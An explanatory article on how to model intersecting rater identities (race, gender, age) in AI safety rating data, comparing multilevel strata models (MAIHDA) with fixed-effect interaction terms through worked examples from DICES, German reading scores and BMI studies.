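# Modeling intersecting rater identities in alignment data: multilevel strata and fixed-effect interactions

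## Why combinations of rater identities are hard to model

Developers of AI systems pay people, called raters or annotators, to judge the systems' outputs, for example by deciding whether a chatbot's reply is safe, whether an image would offend, or which of two answers is better. A rating is one rater's judgement of one item, such as a conversation, a text or an image. Raters often disagree. Part of their disagreement is associated with characteristics such as race, gender and age, and part may be associated with particular combinations of these. The combinations are much harder to study because they soon outnumber the raters as categories are added.

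*Intersectionality in AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2024) describes a conversation in which a person suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when they returned. Sixty-one raters called the reply unsafe and 35 called it safe. The share who called it unsafe was 70% among Black raters and 36% among White raters. An earlier version of the analysis, *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023), reports a total of 104 raters in the United States, eight of them unsure, and smaller gaps for gender (61% of women and 55% of men said unsafe) and age (55% of Gen Z and 67% of Gen X or older). The racial groups are small, so the two percentages represent about 16 of 23 Black raters and 9 of 25 White raters.

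The conversation comes from DICES (Diversity In Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety), a public dataset with unusually many raters for each item. Most annotation tasks use only three to five raters per item, as Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) note in *DICES Dataset*. With three raters, the verdict on the lynching reply depends heavily on who they are. At the rates above, a majority of three White raters would call the reply "unsafe" about 30% of the time, and a majority of three Black raters would do so about 78% of the time.

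Developers use such ratings to test and train systems. In the standard training recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer tunes the chatbot to score well on those predictions. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that this recipe assumes pooling raters' answers recovers the true signal when they disagree. Pooling sometimes does, but the lynching reply's pooled figure of 59% unsafe is equally consistent with every rater being torn and with two groups seeing different things. Training on the pooled figure also favours the larger group. In an example from *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), 60% of raters like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, and the resulting model is simply direct.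 *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reports a similar tilt in safety ratings, where the rules behind the majority vote were closest to those of the largest groups, which in that pool were Gen Z, college graduates, women and White raters.

Some evidence suggests that how ratings are combined affects the finished model. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany and trained models on them in several ways. Training on every rating reduced toxicity roughly 53% more than training on the majority vote. Some of that gain may come from having more training data, since the full set held 5,475 toxicity ratings and a majority vote leaves at most one label for each of 1,761 prompt-response pairs.

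### What a single category misses

A developer could respond by reporting results separately for each race, each gender and each age group. *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (Crenshaw, 1989) explains how this can miss people altogether. Five Black women had sued General Motors, which hired no Black women before 1964 and later laid off all those hired after 1970 because they had the least seniority. The court found no sex discrimination because the company had hired women before 1964, all of them white. The court also dismissed the race claim, suggesting that the plaintiffs join it to another lawsuit, and would not let them combine the two claims.

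Crenshaw used the term intersectionality for what the court had overlooked. She wrote that Black women sometimes experience discrimination in ways similar to white women and sometimes in ways similar to Black men. Often they experience both at once, and sometimes they experience discrimination specifically as Black women, in a form that is "greater than the sum of racism and sexism". Two of the legal obstacles she described also arise when analysing ratings. The judge in the General Motors case feared that new protected classes would multiply by "the mathematical principles of permutation and combination". In a case against Hughes Helicopters, the court let a Black woman use only statistics on Black women, and there were too few of them to prove discrimination.

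Crenshaw was writing about power and law, and a regression captures only part of that. Evans, Leckie and colleagues (2024) stress in *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity* that people at an intersection can have experiences unique to it even when a given outcome shows no statistical interaction, so failing to find one neither proves nor disproves intersectionality. With raters, the outcome is even narrower, because it is only how they judge chatbot replies or images.

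### Strata, main effects and interactions

A stratum is everyone who shares one combination of the categories under study, such as young Black women. Suppose a pool has equal numbers of Black and White men and women, and these (invented) shares call some reply unsafe:

| Stratum | Call it unsafe | Sum of main effects | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 30% | 26% | +4 points |
| White women | 40% | 44% | −4 points |
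| Black men | 50% | 54% | −4 points |
| Black women | 76% | 72% | +4 points |

A main effect is the average difference linked to one category, assumed to be the same across all the others. Black raters average 63% and White raters 35%, so the main effect of race is 28 points. Women average 58% and men 40%, so the main effect of gender is 18 points. Adding half of each effect to the overall mean of 49% gives a predicted mean for Black women of 49 + 14 + 9 = 72%. Their actual mean is 76%. The remaining 4 points are the interaction, the part of a stratum's mean that the sum of main effects does not predict.

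One convention assigns an interaction to all four strata, even though only Black women look unusual. Many analysts instead start from White men at 30%, add 10 points for women and 20 for Black raters, and expect 60% for Black women. They then attribute the 16-point difference between the expected and observed figures to Black women alone. Both conventions reproduce the same four percentages but use different baselines, so the size of an interaction means little until one knows which convention the analyst used.

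Researchers often leave interactions out. The regression by Ali and colleagues has terms for country, gender, age, politics and ethnicity but none for their combinations, so its estimate for Black women simply adds the effect for women to the effect for Black raters. Whether that is good enough depends on the data, and in at least one dataset the broad groups conceal differences between their subgroups. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, divided each group's internal agreement about how harmful AI-generated images were by its agreement with everyone else. Black raters overall scored 1.12 and Gen Z raters overall 1.04. Black Gen Z raters scored 1.39, but Black Gen X raters scored only 1.06, so the older raters agreed with outsiders nearly as much as with one another. This ratio measures cohesion, though, and a cohesive group can still have exactly the mean that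 its main effects predict.

### Fixed and random effects

Analysts can model differences between people as fixed effects or random effects. A fixed effect is a coefficient that interests them in its own right, such as the difference between women and men, and they estimate it without assuming that it is related to the other coefficients. Random effects are a set of differences that are of little interest individually, such as each rater's personal leaning towards calling things unsafe. The analyst assumes that all the leanings come from one bell curve centred on zero, and estimates how wide the curve is.

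Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, write the basic model for ratings on a scale like this:

Hᵢⱼ = β₀ + uᵢ + vⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Hᵢⱼ is the rating that rater i gives item j, β₀ is the overall average, uᵢ is rater i's tendency to rate high or low, vⱼ is item j's tendency to receive high or low ratings, and εᵢⱼ is the residual. Both uᵢ and vⱼ are random effects. To study demographics, the analyst adds fixed effects for ethnicity, age and gender.

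The rater term implies that, for questions about identity, the number of raters matters more than the number of ratings. Homan and colleagues worked with 101,286 ratings, but these came from 252 people who gave about 400 each, and a strict rater is strict in all of them. More ratings from the same person improve the estimate for that person but add very little about other people in the same stratum.

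### Counting the coefficients

Homan and colleagues recorded four gender categories, eight of race or ethnicity, three of age and three of education. That makes 4 × 8 × 3 × 3 = 288 possible strata, more than the number of raters.

In a regression, a variable with k categories takes k − 1 coefficients, because one category serves as the baseline. An interaction between two variables takes the product of their counts, so gender by race needs 3 × 7 = 21. The whole bill looks like this:

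| Terms | Coefficients |
|---|---|
| Main effects | 3 + 7 + 2 + 2 = 14 |
| Two-way interactions | 21 + 6 + 6 + 14 + 14 + 4 = 65 |
| Three-way interactions | 42 + 42 + 12 + 28 = 124 |
| Four-way interactions | 84 |
| All of them | 287 |

A sample of 252 raters is comfortably enough to estimate the 14 main-effect coefficients. Adding the two-way interactions brings the number to 79, or about three raters per coefficient. Including every higher-order interaction brings it to 287, plus an intercept. That model is saturated, meaning that every stratum gets its own mean, and it has more coefficients than raters.

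The averages understate the problem because raters are unevenly distributed across categories. One rater was nonbinary and one chose another gender label. Those two categories account for 144 of the 288 strata, so at least 142 strata are empty. Seven raters fell under "other" for education, which leaves at least 41 more empty. At most 105 strata can contain any raters, and the true number is probably lower because 44 raters gave no race. There are no data for estimating the coefficients for the empty strata. When Homan and colleagues fitted an interaction for Black nonbinary raters, the estimate was 0.02 with a 95% interval from −3.20 to 3.07, which adds little to their prior assumption.

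Merging categories helps, but it can be hard to say what an interaction for a merged group would mean. Homan and colleagues, for example, classed seven raters as "other" race, of whom four were Middle Eastern or North African, one had picked "other" and two had declined to answer. Aroyo and colleagues used few categories, partly to preserve statistical power. Rastogi and colleagues filled every stratum by limiting themselves to two genders, three age groups and five ethnicities and recruiting 23 to 25 people for each of the 30 combinations.

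Larger pools still leave few raters per combination, since they tend to come with more questions about the raters. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) counts 2,535 demographic combinations in a toxicity dataset with 17,280 raters, or about seven per combination. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, also let rater characteristics interact with the language of each item, which produced as many as 5,264 fixed effects. They used a prior (a starting assumption about the coefficients) that pushes small and uncertain coefficients strongly towards zero.

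An analyst who knew which interactions were real could include only those. This was possible in the simulations of *Quantitative methods for descriptive intersectional analysis with binary health outcomes* (2022) because the researchers chose the interactions. With actual raters, nobody knows which interactions are real, and that is the usual reason for considering a saturated model.

### One variance for 273 interactions

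Social epidemiologists faced the same problem in studies of health and addressed it with multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy (MAIHDA). The analyst keeps the main effects as fixed effects and gives each stratum a random effect for its departure from the sum of those main effects. For the DICES raters, this replaces the 273 interaction coefficients (65 + 124 + 84) with a single number, the variance of the departures. The reduction grows with every added category. Another yes-or-no question about the raters would double the strata to 576 and raise the saturated model to 575 coefficients, while the stratum model would need one more main effect. In Evans and colleagues' worked example, 13 coefficients and one variance replace 384 coefficients.

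The stratum model assumes that departures from the main effects are independent draws from one normal distribution with a mean of zero. Before looking at the data, the analyst therefore treats every stratum as equally likely to depart, upwards or downwards, and related strata share only their main effects. If Black women of every age and education level depart from the main effects in the same direction, a fixed Black-by-woman coefficient can express that in one number, whereas the stratum model treats it as nine separate draws that happen to agree. A normal distribution is also a poor description if 287 strata follow the main effects and one departs enormously. The variance of the departures doesn't help predict ratings in empty strata, where the best available prediction is still the sum of the main effects.

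### Three positions

Evans and colleagues favor modeling strata as random effects because this requires fewer parameters, gives more stable estimates for small strata, and measures how much of the variation lies between strata.

Homan and colleagues chose fixed interactions instead. Their models are also multilevel, with random effects for raters and conversations, but they let race interact with selected variables such as gender and age. They chose race because earlier research had found that it interacts with other characteristics especially often. An interaction coefficient in these models estimates a specific difference, such as how much the gap between women and men differs between South Asian and White raters.

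Other researchers doubt that demographic groups, alone or in combination, reveal much about individual raters. Maurer and colleagues list studies that disagree about whether demographic information helps predict ratings. Across the eight datasets that Saakyan and colleagues examined, adding demographics to the models reduced the variance between raters by about 5% on average. Those models included main effects but no interactions.

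## The case for treating identity combinations as strata

Researchers developed multilevel models for people who share a place, such as pupils in a school or residents of a neighbourhood. Clare Evans's 2015 doctoral dissertation at Harvard applied them to people who share a combination of identities. *A multilevel approach to modeling health inequalities* (Evans, Williams and colleagues, 2018) then used the method to study the body mass index (BMI) of 32,788 American adults, sorted into 384 strata by gender, race or ethnicity, education, income and age. Merlo's commentary on that article, *Multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy (MAIHDA)* (2018), gave the method its name and welcomed it as a "new gold standard". *Clarifications on the Intersectional MAIHDA Approach* (Evans, Borrell and colleagues, 2024) quotes that phrase in a reply to critics.

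In the method's name, "individual heterogeneity" refers to how much people differ within a stratum. "Discriminatory accuracy" means how well a piece of information separates people with one outcome from people with another, and is unrelated to discrimination in the sense of unfair treatment.

One objection Evans and colleagues raised to ordinary interaction terms in 2018 was that only some groups get one. With white men as the baseline, for example, only Black women do. They also worried that using the most privileged group as the baseline treats it as the norm. In MAIHDA, the analyst compares each stratum with the sum of its own main effects, so any stratum can depart from what those effects predict. In the BMI data, both low-income Black women and high-income white men tended to be heavier than predicted. An analysis with high-income white men as its baseline could not have shown the result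 for those men.

Advocates also hope to find groups that do not stand out in tables for a single category. Evans (2026), in *Using Multilevel Models for Intersectional Inequities Research (MAIHDA)*, gives the misuse of prescription opioids as an example. When researchers divided a 2015 survey of 43,409 people into 72 strata, the high-risk groups included low-income white men aged 18 to 29, with a predicted misuse rate of 13.0%, and high-income Black women of the same age, with 10.2%. In American figures on overdose deaths by age, sex and race, the group that stood out was middle-aged white men, and in separate survey figures on misuse by poverty status, it was people with low or middle incomes. The comparison with the death figures is loose, because misuse and overdose death are different outcomes. Still, a table by race or a table by sex would not have singled out young, high-income Black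 women.

### Identity as a property of the stratum

Suppose researchers studying asthma in a city record one air pollution figure for each neighbourhood and assign it to every resident. Pollution can then help explain why one neighbourhood has more asthma than another, but not why two people in the same neighbourhood differ.

Gender behaves the same way when it helps define a stratum. Everyone in the stratum of young Black women is a woman, so gender cannot account for any difference among them. An ordinary regression treats gender as a characteristic of each person, whereas MAIHDA treats it as a characteristic of the stratum, alongside race and age. This is why, when Evans and colleagues added the main effects to their BMI model, the variance between strata fell from 1.823 to 0.643, while the variance within strata barely changed (34.506 before, 34.511 after).

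Advocates also have a theoretical reason for treating identity combinations as strata. Prior, Evans and colleagues (2022) argue in *Sociodemographic inequalities in student achievement* that treating the categories as properties of the stratum keeps attention on social processes and helps avoid blaming people for their group's results. Evans describes a shared position in systems of oppression as a type of environment that, like a shared school, makes people's outcomes more similar.

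The equations don't depend on that theory and would work equally well for strata defined by blood type and shoe size, so a good fit is no evidence that the strata are social environments. The analogy with schools is also imperfect. Evans notes that treating schools as a level means thinking of the schools in the study as a sample from a population of schools, but the 384 identity combinations are all that those categories allow. Their normal distribution is therefore best read as an assumption about how widely strata spread around their expected means.

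### The null model and the additive model

The analyst first fits a null model, which contains strata but no identity variables:

yᵢⱼ = β₀ + uⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here yᵢⱼ is the outcome of person i in stratum j. From here on, j indexes strata, not items as in the earlier model of ratings. β₀ is the average across strata, uⱼ is stratum j's departure from that average, and eᵢⱼ is the person's departure from their stratum's mean. Both departures are normally distributed with mean zero and variances σ²u and σ²e, respectively. This model has one outcome per person, so it needs further terms for raters who judge many items.

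The variance partition coefficient (VPC) is the share of the total variance that lies between strata:

VPC = σ²u / (σ²u + σ²e)

It is also the correlation between the outcomes of two people picked at random from the same stratum. At 0% the strata resemble random samples of the population, and at 100% knowing a person's stratum would be enough to predict their outcome exactly.

*The Statistical Advantages of Multilevel Analysis of Individual Heterogeneity and Discriminatory Accuracy* (Leckie, Bell and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with the reading scores of 5,451 German 15-year-olds who took PISA, an international school test, in 2018. The scores have a mean of 498 and a standard deviation of 106. Two genders, two immigrant backgrounds (native or immigrant), two levels of parental education and five levels of parental occupation make 40 strata of 3 to 512 students each. In the null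 model, the variance is 1,698.3 between strata and 9,011.7 within them, so the VPC is 1,698.3 / 10,710 = 15.9%.

The additive model adds the main effects:

yᵢⱼ = β₀ + β₁x₁ⱼ + … + βₚxₚⱼ + uⱼ + eᵢⱼ

The x variables are the identity categories, and they carry only the subscript j because they belong to strata. The term uⱼ is now the stratum residual, which is the difference between the stratum's mean and the sum of its main effects. It includes all the two-way, three-way and higher interactions.

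In the German data, boys score 25.6 points below girls and immigrants 42.5 points below natives. Having a parent with a university entrance certificate adds 29.8 points, and having a parent in the highest occupational group rather than the lowest adds 62.6. With these effects in the model, the variance between strata falls from 1,698.3 to 144.4. The proportional change in variance (PCV) expresses the drop as a share of the original:

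PCV = (σ²u in the null model − σ²u in the additive model) / σ²u in the null model

Leckie and colleagues report that the main effects account for 91.2% of the variance between strata. (The two variances as printed give 91.5%, perhaps because the published figure averages the ratio over many simulation draws.) The remaining variance, about a tenth, is in the stratum residuals, which have a standard deviation of about 12 points. Six of the 40 residuals are 10 points or larger, but only one is statistically distinguishable from zero. It belongs to native girls whose parents have both the certificate and a top-group occupation. These girls already had the highest expected score and exceeded it by around 15 points.

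Many safety ratings are yes-or-no judgements, so the analyst needs logistic versions of the two models, which predict the log-odds of a "yes". These versions have no σ²e to estimate, so the tutorial by Evans and colleagues uses 3.29, the variance of the standard logistic distribution, in its place. The size of an interaction can depend on whether it is measured in probabilities or log-odds. Suppose 10% of White men, 20% of White women and 30% of Black men call a reply unsafe. Adding the gaps in percentage points predicts 40% for Black women, while adding them in log-odds predicts 49%. If 49% of Black women call the reply unsafe, there is a nine-point interaction in percentage points and none in log-odds. The tutorial therefore recommends converting results back into probabilities and subtracting the probability that the main effects alone imply.

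### Reliability and shrinkage

The analyst can use the two models to predict each stratum's mean. The simplest estimate is the average outcome among the people observed in the stratum, which a saturated regression also gives, but it is noisy when the stratum is small. In the BMI study, the observed obesity rate was 0% in some tiny strata and 100% in others.

A multilevel model weighs the simple mean by its reliability:

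R = σ²u / (σ²u + σ²e/n)

The numerator is the variance of the true stratum means. The denominator adds σ²e/n, the variance that comes from having sampled only n people. R is thus the share of the variation in simple means that is real. It rises towards 1 as the stratum grows. The predicted mean is

R × simple mean + (1 − R) × model's expectation

A stratum's expected value is the overall average, here 478, in the null model and the sum of the stratum's main effects in the additive model. Three small German strata where the parents have a top-group occupation but no university entrance certificate show how much this difference can matter.

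| Stratum | Students | Simple mean | R, null | Prediction, null | Expectation, additive | R, additive | Prediction, additive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native boys | 14 | 463 | 0.73 | 468 | 505 | 0.18 | 497 |
| Native girls | 8 | 536 | 0.60 | 512 | 531 | 0.11 | 532 |
| Immigrant boys | 3 | 362 | 0.36 | 438 | 463 | 0.05 | 458 |

For the 14 native boys, the sampling variance is 9,011.7 / 14 = 644, so R in the null model is 1,698 / (1,698 + 644) = 0.73. The prediction is therefore weighted almost three-quarters toward their own average and the rest toward the overall average, which is only 15 points higher. The result is 468, slightly above their own average.

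The additive model starts from a reference stratum at 468.4, subtracts 25.6 for being boys and adds 62.6 for the parents' occupation, which makes 505. The boys' actual average is 42 points lower. Their reliability, R, has dropped to 144 / (144 + 644) = 0.18, even though the 14 students are the same, because R now concerns how far this stratum departs from what its main effects predict. Such departures are typically about 12 points, and the average of 14 students has a standard error of about 25, so the 42-point shortfall could easily be mostly luck. The prediction therefore keeps only 18% of the shortfall and is 497.

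No one knows the true mean for these boys, so the example cannot show which prediction is best. If their true mean is 463, the additive model overstates their reading by 34 points and hides the largest problem in the table.

A lower reliability does not always mean a bigger correction. For the eight native girls, the null model lowers the estimate from 536 to 512 because it pulls it toward the average for all students. The additive model pulls it toward 531, the value expected for native girls with such parents, so the estimate hardly changes.

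The formula gives the data and the expectation equal weight when the stratum size is σ²e/σ²u, which is five or six students in the German null model and 62 in the additive model. If ratings had the same variances as these reading scores, the strata of 23 to 25 raters that Rastogi and colleagues recruited would have a reliability of about 0.28 in the additive model.

### Why a biased prediction can be more accurate

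Shrinkage introduces deliberate bias, and Leckie and colleagues work out when that bias is worthwhile. They assume that the additive model is true and that its coefficients and variances are known, so only the stratum means remain to be predicted.

Fix one stratum with true mean μ and model's expectation m, and imagine sampling n people from it over and over. The simple mean averages out at μ. The prediction averages out at Rμ + (1 − R)m, so its bias is

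bias = −(1 − R)(μ − m)

The minus sign means that the prediction errs towards the model's expectation. Only the simple mean varies from sample to sample, with variance σ²e/n, and multiplying it by R multiplies that variance by R². Mean squared error (MSE) is the variance plus the square of the bias:

MSE = R²σ²e/n + (1 − R)²(μ − m)²

For the simple mean, R is 1, so there is no bias and the error is σ²e/n. Shrinking lowers this variance but adds bias.

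Leckie and colleagues illustrate this with an outcome variance of 1, a VPC of 15%, a PCV of 90% and ten people per stratum. With these values, σ²e/n is 0.085, and R is 0.64 in the null model and 0.15 in the additive model. The last column below shows the error averaged over all strata.

| Predictor | Bias | Variance | Average MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple mean | 0 | 0.085 | 0.085 |
| Null model | −0.36 × distance from overall mean | 0.035 | 0.054 |
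| Additive model | −0.85 × distance from sum of main effects | 0.002 | 0.013 |

Bias grows fastest in the additive model, which discards 85% of any departure from the main effects. It still has the lowest expected error because those departures are usually small. Their variance here is 0.015, compared with 0.085 for the noise in a simple mean. Averaged over all strata, the MSE of a shrunken prediction is R × σ²e/n, which is R times that of the simple mean. Shrinkage therefore improves accuracy a lot when reliability is low, because simple means are then mostly noise.

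The same pattern holds across all the strata. With ten people per stratum, the correlation between predicted and true means is 0.80 for simple means and 0.96 for the additive model. The null model also scores 0.80, because with equal stratum sizes it shrinks every mean toward the overall mean by the same proportion, which leaves the ranking unchanged. Simple means also exaggerate inequality between strata, with a variance of 0.235 compared with the true 0.150. The null model understates it at 0.096, and the additive model is closest at 0.137. The additive model's advantage is largest when strata are small, the VPC is low and the PCV is high. The three methods converge when strata are large.

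### When shrinkage loses

Shrinkage does worse than the simple mean for a stratum that lies far enough from the model's expectation. Setting the two errors equal puts the boundary at

|μ − m| = σu × √(1 + 1/R)

In the example above, the boundary for the null model is 0.62 standard deviations of the outcome. Leckie and colleagues give a case just beyond it, a stratum whose true mean is 0.7 below average, where the null model's error is 0.099 and the simple mean's is 0.085. For the additive model, the boundary is a departure of 0.34 from the sum of main effects. If departures follow the assumed normal distribution, only about one stratum in 180 departs by at least that much. For the 14 German boys, the boundary is about 31 points, so the additive prediction should be more accurate than the simple mean unless boys like them truly average less than about 475.

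These odds depend on the stratum effects being normally distributed. If most strata follow the main effects closely and a few depart from them widely, the variance σ²u will be small, the model will shrink all strata strongly toward the main effects, and the few exceptional strata will have the worst predictions. That is acceptable for someone who wants good estimates overall, but less so for someone looking for the one group that the main effects misdescribe, because the average error can be low even if the errors fall on that group. Leckie and colleagues accept that researchers who care more about avoiding bias than about overall accuracy may prefer simple means.

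Shrinkage also affects groups unevenly. It is strongest in the smallest strata, which tend to contain people who belong to several marginalised groups. The predictions for these strata are as stable as the data allow, but they are also the least able to show anything distinctive about the people in them. In their tutorial, Evans and colleagues recommend checking whether the very small strata all belong to one minority, because the estimates for that minority will then be systematically more conservative than the rest.

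The approach is also weak when many strata share an interaction, such as one common to Black women of every age. Leckie and colleagues concede that a fixed coefficient could improve the predictions when such an interaction is large and the data are ample. They expect the gain to be small, since main effects usually account for most of the variance between strata. That is reasonable for the average stratum, but the gain would be concentrated in the strata that the interaction affects, and they say this needs further study.

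In practice the variances must also be estimated. The usual maximum-likelihood methods treat the estimated σ²u as exact, which makes the intervals around stratum residuals too narrow and produces false discoveries. Leckie and colleagues prefer Bayesian estimation because it accounts for the uncertainty in σ²u. The simulations in *Using Shrinkage in Multilevel Models to Understand Intersectionality* (Bell, Holman and Jones, 2019) also showed too little shrinkage when real effects were missing from the fixed part of the model, although the multilevel approach still outperformed fixed effects.

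In the founding article on the strata approach, Evans and colleagues (2018) wrote that the older fixed-effects method may be preferable when there are fewer than about 20 interactions, partly because a variance estimated from a handful of strata means little. Crossing two race categories with two gender categories, for example, makes only four strata.

### Typical published values

Leckie and colleagues report that most applications find a VPC between 1% and 20% and a PCV between 60% and 95%. So 80% to 99% of the variation is among people within the same stratum, and main effects account for most of the differences between strata. The table adds results from *Intersectional inequality in general and central obesity* (Hutchinson, Darko and colleagues, 2026), which divided 452,339 British adults into 320 strata by income, neighbourhood deprivation, sex, ethnicity and age. The table's last column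 gives the VPC of the additive model, which is the share of all variance that remains between strata after main effects are included.

| Outcome | VPC, null | PCV | VPC, additive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading scores, Germany | 15.9% | 91.2% | 1.6% |
| BMI, United States | 5.0% | 64.7% | 1.8% |
| BMI, Britain | 6.5% | 73.5% | 1.8% |
| Fat mass index, Britain | 25.2% | 96.5% | 1.2% |
| Waist-to-height ratio, Britain | 9.1% | 78.0% | 2.1% |

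The first two columns vary a great deal, but the last barely changes, with interactions accounting for one or two per cent of the differences between people in each dataset. American BMI and German reading scores have nearly the same share of variance left over after the main effects, even though their PCVs are 65% and 91%. The PCVs differ mainly because the main effects are much stronger for reading, not because the interactions are much weaker.

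A high VPC need not reflect intersectional effects either. Fat mass index measures body fat relative to height and is much higher in women than in men. The coefficient that Hutchinson and colleagues report for sex implies that this difference accounts for roughly four-fifths of the variance between their strata. Income, deprivation, ethnicity and age, which also define the strata, contributed comparatively little to the 25%.

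A PCV close to 100% can also hide an important exception. Suppose that 383 of the 384 American strata matched their main effects perfectly and the remaining one was 4 BMI points above its expected mean. That is a large difference for the people in that stratum, but it would add only about 0.04 to a between-stratum variance of 1.82, and the PCV would still be about 98%. The tutorial by Evans and colleagues therefore recommends inspecting the individual stratum residuals, and notes that real interactions can go undetected in small samples. Researchers disagree about how to interpret these residuals.

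### Large gaps and poor prediction

The VPC also measures discriminatory accuracy. Merlo and others had long criticised the "tyranny of averages", their term for comparing group means without considering how widely people vary around them. The low VPCs in the table quantify this problem, since they mean that most of the variation is within strata rather than between them.

In the American BMI data, stratum means have a standard deviation of 1.35, and individuals within a stratum have one of 5.9. The means of a stratum one standard deviation above average and a stratum one standard deviation below differ by 2.7 BMI points, or nearly 8 kilograms for someone 1.70 metres tall. That difference is large enough to matter for public health. Yet if BMI follows a normal distribution within strata, a random person from the heavier stratum has a higher BMI than a random person from the lighter one only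 about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Conversely, groups can differ meaningfully even when the VPC is low. The tutorial by Evans and colleagues cites a study of birthweight with a VPC of 2.9% among single births. The predicted means of the highest and lowest strata still differed by a clinically meaningful 388 grams. Birthweight varies for so many other reasons that even a gap of this size accounts for little of the total variation.

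For yes-or-no outcomes, analysts can use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). In the tutorial's simulated diabetes data, this is the probability that a random person with diabetes belongs to a higher-risk stratum than a random person without it. It ranges from 0.5 (no better than chance) to 1. Predicted rates of diabetes ran from 4.9% in the lowest stratum to 40.5% in the highest, but the AUC was only 0.68. Even in the highest-risk stratum, most people did not have diabetes, and many people with diabetes belonged to strata with moderate rates.

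Prior and colleagues illustrate what this means for policy with an example in which boys score 10 points below girls on average. If the two distributions barely overlap, a programme of extra help for boys will reach the pupils who need it. If they overlap heavily, it will miss many struggling girls and include many boys who are doing well. A programme for everyone, with more support where the need is greater, may then work better.

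Researchers can use the differences between stratum means to decide whom to recruit, and discriminatory accuracy (how well a rater's stratum predicts their individual judgments) to decide whether one rater can stand in for another in the same stratum. Leaving out a stratum could shift the average safety rating even if a rater's stratum is a poor predictor of how they would judge any given reply.

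## The case for fixed-effect interactions

MAIHDA suits researchers who want a reasonable estimate for every stratum, but researchers are often interested in one in particular. For example, they may suspect that South Asian women judge chatbot replies more strictly than their race and gender would separately predict, and want an estimate of that difference with an interval around it. A fixed-effect interaction provides both, and the estimate depends very little on ratings from the other strata.

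### A claim that can turn out false

*Evaluating Claims of Intersectionality* (Block, Golder and Golder, 2023) makes the general case for studying intersectionality with interaction models. Scholars of intersectionality broadly agree that categories such as race, gender and class cannot be separated, and some conclude that interaction models are the wrong tool. Block and colleagues instead treat inseparability as a claim about one outcome in one setting, which data can refute. They summarize this as "no interaction effect, no intersectionality". If the outcome depends on gender alone, on race alone, or on each separately, the claim is false in that setting.

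Testing the claim takes people from every combination of the categories, including the privileged ones. Two invented sets of ratings show why:

| Share calling a reply unsafe | White men | Black men | White women | Black women | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reply | 30% | 50% | 40% | 60% | none |
| Second reply | 30% | 50% | 50% | 50% | −20 points |

Researchers who recruited only women would find a racial gap for the first reply and might call it intersectional, although the gap among men is just as large. For the second reply, they would find no gap and miss that race matters for men. Analysts who split their sample by gender and compare the results are therefore running an interaction analysis, even if they don't call it one.

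Block and colleagues also point out that an analyst can write the same model with product terms, such as Black × woman, or with a separate indicator for each of the four groups. Both versions give identical group means. MAIHDA also compares every combination, so the disagreement narrows to whether the departures from the main effects should share a distribution.

Two yes-or-no categories can intersect in 15 ways by their count, and a theory usually implies just one, so finding an interaction is not enough to support a theory. They ask researchers to commit to five predictions, which Matt Golder sets out in an online guide to interaction models. Suppose a theory holds that being Black and being a woman each make a rater stricter, and that each strengthens the other's effect. It predicts that Black men are stricter than White men, Black women are stricter than White women, White women are stricter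 than White men, and Black women are stricter than Black men. Its fifth prediction is that the racial gap is wider among women than among men, and the gender gap is wider among Black raters than among White raters. The second reply in the table has an interaction but contradicts three of these predictions.

The slogan is hard to fault as a rule for claims about the ratings, but it holds only once the analyst has chosen between percentage points and log-odds. Evans and colleagues would not extend it to the raters' lives.

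### What a named coefficient offers

A researcher can predict the sign of the East Asian × woman coefficient, and another team can check it with new raters. A stratum residual is harder to use this way because it combines every interaction that affects the stratum and because the model shrinks it toward zero.

The named coefficient also pools evidence from many strata. If half of the 24 East Asian raters in the DICES data were women, three age groups and three education groups would spread those 12 women over nine strata, or about 1.3 per stratum. If ratings had the same ratio of variances as the German reading scores, an additive MAIHDA model would keep only about 2% of each stratum's observed departure from the additive prediction, even if all nine departed in the same direction. A single fixed coefficient for East Asian women would instead use the ratings from all 12.

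Fixed-effect interactions also don't require the departures to follow a bell curve. The model can estimate a large departure for a single exceptional combination without shrinking it, whereas MAIHDA would shrink it heavily.

Using theory to choose interactions also keeps the model manageable. Homan and colleagues let race interact with gender and age, which takes 35 coefficients instead of the 273 that a saturated model of their identity categories would need. But leaving out an interaction fixes it at exactly zero, which is a stronger assumption than giving it a normal distribution, so fixed effects work best when theory correctly identifies which interactions matter. Homan and colleagues' model has no term for gender by age or for any combination of three categories, so it could not have detected an effect specific to young Black women.

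### The DICES analysis

The analysis by Homan and colleagues is a good test of the approach because the dataset is large and the researchers chose their interactions on theoretical grounds. It covers 101,286 ratings of 1,340 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. The ratings came in three phases:

| Phase | Conversations | Raters | Where they lived | Ratings |
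|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 990 | 96 | India and United States | 31,770 |
| 2 | the same 990 | 96 (13 also in phase 1) | India and United States | 33,116 |
| 3 | 350 new ones | 104 | United States | 36,400 |

For the third phase, Aroyo and colleagues planned for 120 raters, ten for each combination of three age groups and four racial groups. They recruited 123 and later removed 19 for poor work. They also balanced the pool by gender, but gender did not define the 12 combinations. Splitting each combination by gender leaves about four raters per group.

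Across all phases, Homan and colleagues excluded 31 raters as unreliable. They flagged raters who worked implausibly fast or slowly, repeatedly gave the same answer, or disagreed with the others unusually often, and then reviewed each one by hand. The disagreement criterion is awkward in a study of disagreement, because a sincere rater with an uncommon view can look much like a careless one.

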